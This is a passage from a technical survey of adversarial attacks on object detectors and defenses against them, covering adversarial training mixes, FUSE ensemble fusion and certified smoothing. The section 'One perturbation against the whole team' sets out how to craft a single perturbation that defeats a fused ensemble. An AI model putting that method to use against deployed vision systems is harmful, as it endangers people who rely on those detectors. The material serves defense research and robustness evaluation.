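| YOLOv3, OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| YOLOv3, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
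| Faster R-CNN, no fine-tuning | 79.3 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 3.4 | 65.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, clean images | 80.4 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, CAA 30 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, EBAD 50 | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD 50 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 |

The best overall mix was 75 percent OSFD images and 25 percent EBAD images. With it, YOLOv3 keeps at least 64.8 mAP under every attack in the table, while the undefended version falls as low as 6.0. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD changes labels and OSFD disrupts both boxes and labels.

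Compared with fine-tuning on clean images, the mix lowers clean mAP by 2.8 points for YOLOv3 and 6.1 points for Faster R-CNN. These losses are modest compared with the large gains under attack.

The gains are smaller against attacks that weren't in the training images. Faster R-CNN scores only 38.0 against OSFD after training on CAA, and 33.7 after training on EBAD. An attacker can choose a method that the defender left out, so the lowest score in a row is more informative than the average. The best mix left out only one strong attack in the table, CAA, which like EBAD is a mislabeling attack built on several detectors. The benchmark didn't test these defended detectors against TOG, DAG, RAP or UEA.

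Winter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only on attacked images, because adding clean ones raises clean accuracy a little but lowers accuracy under attack much more. Whether this is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. Faster R-CNN scores 77.8 on clean images and 58.0 under the OSFD attack when a quarter of its training images are OSFD images, compared with 74.5 and 67.4 when all of them are. The detector trained mostly on clean images has the higher average score if attackers alter fewer than about one image in four.

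Small differences between the mixes may be due to chance. YOLOv3's clean score is 74.1 with 25 percent OSFD images, 71.8 with 50 percent, 72.8 with 75 percent and 73.5 with 100 percent, which is not a steady trend.

### Whether the test attacks were adaptive

Winter and colleagues write that they made the attacked images on "the tested detector", but they don't say whether they made new ones after fine-tuning it. Several of their results suggest that they reused the old ones.

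The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scores higher under a weaker version of CAA (73.9) than on clean images (73.5), and the one trained on EBAD scores higher under a weaker version of EBAD (70.0) than on clean images (68.7). Training only on attacked images might make a detector better suited to perturbed images, but an attack that followed the detector's current gradients should still have lowered its score.

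Fine-tuning on clean images includes no defense, yet it raises YOLOv3's mAP under EBAD, the weaker attack, from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the training and test images. But if they reused the attacked test images, fine-tuning would also have moved the weights away from those the attack exploited. That would explain why fine-tuning barely helps against OSFD, which transfers well between detectors.

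The attacked training images were probably also fixed in advance. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, so attacking the 5,011 training images once takes about 61 hours on one graphics card, and repeating this for each of YOLOv3's 50 training passes would take four months. Adversarial training is defined as using a new attack at every step, so these detectors may be less robust than ones trained that way.

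The scores in the table are therefore best read as an upper limit on the accuracy the detectors would keep under an adaptive attack. Even transferred attacks can considerably reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained detector, as they did with the defended DN-DETR in the experiments by Li, Chen and Hu.

### How FUSE combines several detectors

*Robust Object Detection Fusion against Deception* (Chow and Liu, 2021) proposes FUSE, a defense that combines the outputs of several detectors run on the same image. A graph algorithm groups the boxes that seem to show the same object, and FUSE then combines the detectors' evidence on whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. FUSE selects detectors that differ from one another, and can train them jointly to increase their differences, so that they are less likely to fail together.

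*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed procedure of this kind. It is easiest to follow on the sample input that Chow and Liu published with their code. There, Faster R-CNN and SSD512 each report a train with a confidence of 1.00, and YOLOv3 reports it with 0.98. SSD512 also reports a potted plant at 0.24, and YOLOv3 reports two people and a car, all at 0.07 or less.

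The procedure first drops every detection below its detector's confidence threshold. It then builds a graph for each class, where each detection is a point and a line joins any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. The three train boxes have pairwise IoUs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.84, so lines connect all three.

Next, the algorithm divides each graph into cliques, which are groups where every point connects to every other. It chooses the division with the largest total IoU inside the groups. A clique counts as an object only if at least half of the detectors contributed to it. All three detectors contributed to the train's clique. Only one contributed to each of the cliques for the potted plant, the people and the car, so fusion rejects them even if their confidence is above the threshold.

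Finally, the algorithm averages the coordinates of the boxes in each accepted clique, weighted by confidence. The fused train box runs from about (133, 190) to (210, 304) and keeps the highest confidence, 1.00. The other boxes in the clique stay in the output, in case they show a second object of the same class close by, but with a lower confidence:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p\,(1 - \mathrm{IoU})$$

YOLOv3's train box has an IoU of 0.89 with the fused box, so its confidence drops from 0.98 to about 0.11.

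If an attack breaks only YOLOv3, this vote protects the output against all the main kinds of error. A train that YOLOv3 misses still gets two votes, a person it falsely detects gets only one, and a train it labels "bus" is outvoted by two votes for "train". With only two detectors, one vote is half the total, which is enough to let every false box through.

Fusion also fails when most of the combined detectors make the same mistake. In a photograph from Wu, Chow and colleagues, SSD512 and YOLOv3 both miss a bus, and so does the fused output. Adding a semantic segmentation network lets the fused output include the bus, with a confidence of 0.57. To fuse this network's output with the detectors' boxes, the method draws a box around each connected area of pixels with the same label and uses the average pixel score as the box's confidence.

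### Why fusion depends on weak transfer

When Chow and colleagues introduced TOG, they cited weak transfer of attacks between detectors as a reason to build varied ensembles. They had seen the same attack affect detectors differently, and suggested that each detector's weak spots depend on its structure and training. A perturbation that transfers well removes the benefit of voting because it makes several detectors wrong at once.

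A 2024 experiment on COCO compared two differently built ensembles of three YOLOv3 detectors each, using TOG adversarial images made on one member of each ensemble. The table gives mAP.

| Ensemble and images | Attacked member | Other two members | Fused output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 60.0 | 59.9 and 58.9 | 60.5 |
| A, TOG | 2.6 | 9.6 and 10.0 | 10.7 |
| B, clean | 55.9 | 53.4 and 56.7 | 57.8 |
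| B, TOG | 2.2 | 50.2 and 49.2 | 53.4 |

The attack transfers to every member of ensemble A, and fusing their outputs recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. In ensemble B, the attack mostly affects one member, and the fused output keeps 92 percent of its clean mAP. On VOC, the attack transfers less within ensemble A, and both ensembles keep more than 80 percent of their clean mAP.

Ensemble B is more vulnerable to TOG images made on a YOLOv3 outside the ensemble, which lower its fused score to 44.6. Its three members differ enough to keep attacks from transferring between them, but they all share some weaknesses with the outside detector.

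Under DAG, ensemble B's fused score on COCO fell to 43.6, below the scores of its two untargeted members (46.5 and 47.5). On VOC, both ensembles also scored below their untargeted members. DAG mostly swaps labels, so the attacked member may have added confident wrong boxes to the fused output, whereas a member that detects nothing adds no boxes.

Combining detectors with different designs should help against attacks that transfer weakly between them. When researchers trained six detectors on traffic signs, images generated with the TOG attack against YOLOv3 lowered its mAP from 0.997 to 0.054, while YOLOv4, YOLOv7, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RTMDet lost at most 0.004 each. The task was easy, since every detector scored at least 0.969 on clean images.

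UEA would be a harder test because the adversarial images it made against Faster R-CNN transferred to other detectors far better than those of the other three attacks in the 2020 comparison.

OSFD is more dangerous still, because in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD images made on YOLOv3 alone nearly disabled YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR. A team of any three of these detectors would have few correct boxes left to combine, and the attacker wouldn't need to know that the system used fusion. Adding DINO, which is more resistant, would give each object one fairly reliable vote, but a team of three or four detectors needs two votes.

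### One perturbation against the whole team

An adaptive attacker can compute a single perturbation against all the members. The graph partition has no useful gradient, but the attacker doesn't need one. To hide objects, it's enough to add up TOG's vanishing loss over the K members:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{obj}^{(k)}(x',\varnothing)$$

If this works on most of the team, the objects lose the vote.

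Wu, Chow and colleagues analyze an attacker who raises the average loss of N members. For a small perturbation, the possible increase is proportional to the size of the average gradient. If every member's gradient has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their result simplifies to

$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If an ensemble has three members whose gradients are uncorrelated, an attacker can raise its average loss 58 percent as much as a single detector's. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 82 percent, and adding members cannot bring it below 71 percent. The theorem assumes independent gradients, which would make every correlation zero, so the correlated case is better treated as a guide than as a proven result.

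Under this approximation, an attacker can cancel the benefit of three ensemble members, even if they are independent, by increasing the perturbation from 8 brightness levels to about 14, a factor of about 1.7.

The toy linear detector from the TOG section illustrates this for a single object. Suppose three such detectors have weights of equal size but unrelated signs, and the attacker moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers the score of at least two of them. For each detector, three quarters of the changes lower its score. This is the same share as in the universal-perturbation example, so each objectness score again drops from 0.95 to 0.63. All three scores are below a threshold of 0.7, so the fused output misses the object.

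In experiments, a single perturbation has broken two detectors at once. Summed DAG perturbations broke two Faster R-CNN models with different backbones, and CAA works across detectors of different designs. At CAA's lower strength setting, the same images cut YOLOv3's mAP by 84 percent and Faster R-CNN's by 89 percent, though Winter and colleagues found that the largest pixel change in each image averaged 44 levels.

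YOLOX, which CAA didn't use as a source, lost only 4 percent. It still couldn't protect a system that combined these three detectors, because at least two must detect an object for it to count. Winter and colleagues didn't run a combined system, so this is an inference from the separate scores.

In their abstract, Chow and Liu claim strong robustness across eleven detectors and two datasets, but they don't mention an attack on the whole team. The 2024 TOG scores don't cover such an attack either, because they come from attacks on one member or an outside detector.

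*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested an image classification defense that rejects an image if any of three filters flags it as adversarial. The attack treated the classifier and filters as a single network with an extra class for "adversarial", then searched for images that avoided that class. It evaded all three filters. Images that fooled one filter often fooled the others, so combining them added little security. Object detectors may differ from one another more than these filters did, but an attacker can likewise target a fusion of detectors as a single system.

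### Image changes and certified limits

Some attacks lose most of their effect after a simple change to the image. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG lowered DETR's mAP on VOC from 80.3 to 13.2, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions restored it to 66.6. This test didn't include an adaptive attacker, who could include the resizing in the gradient computation and look for a perturbation that survives it. JPEG compression can also weaken a perturbation, though Winter and colleagues don't consider it a complete defense by itself.

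Certified defenses prove a limit on the damage from any perturbation of a given size, including an adaptive one. Winter and colleagues describe an early method for detectors that uses median smoothing. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate. A small perturbation can shift the distribution of these results only slightly, so the method can calculate how far the median could move.

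The guarantee covers perturbations up to a chosen L2 size, but small changes spread over the whole image can add up to a large L2 distance. On a 300 by 300 color image, TOG's budget allows a distance of about 16, so a certificate would have to extend to that distance to cover every perturbation TOG could make.
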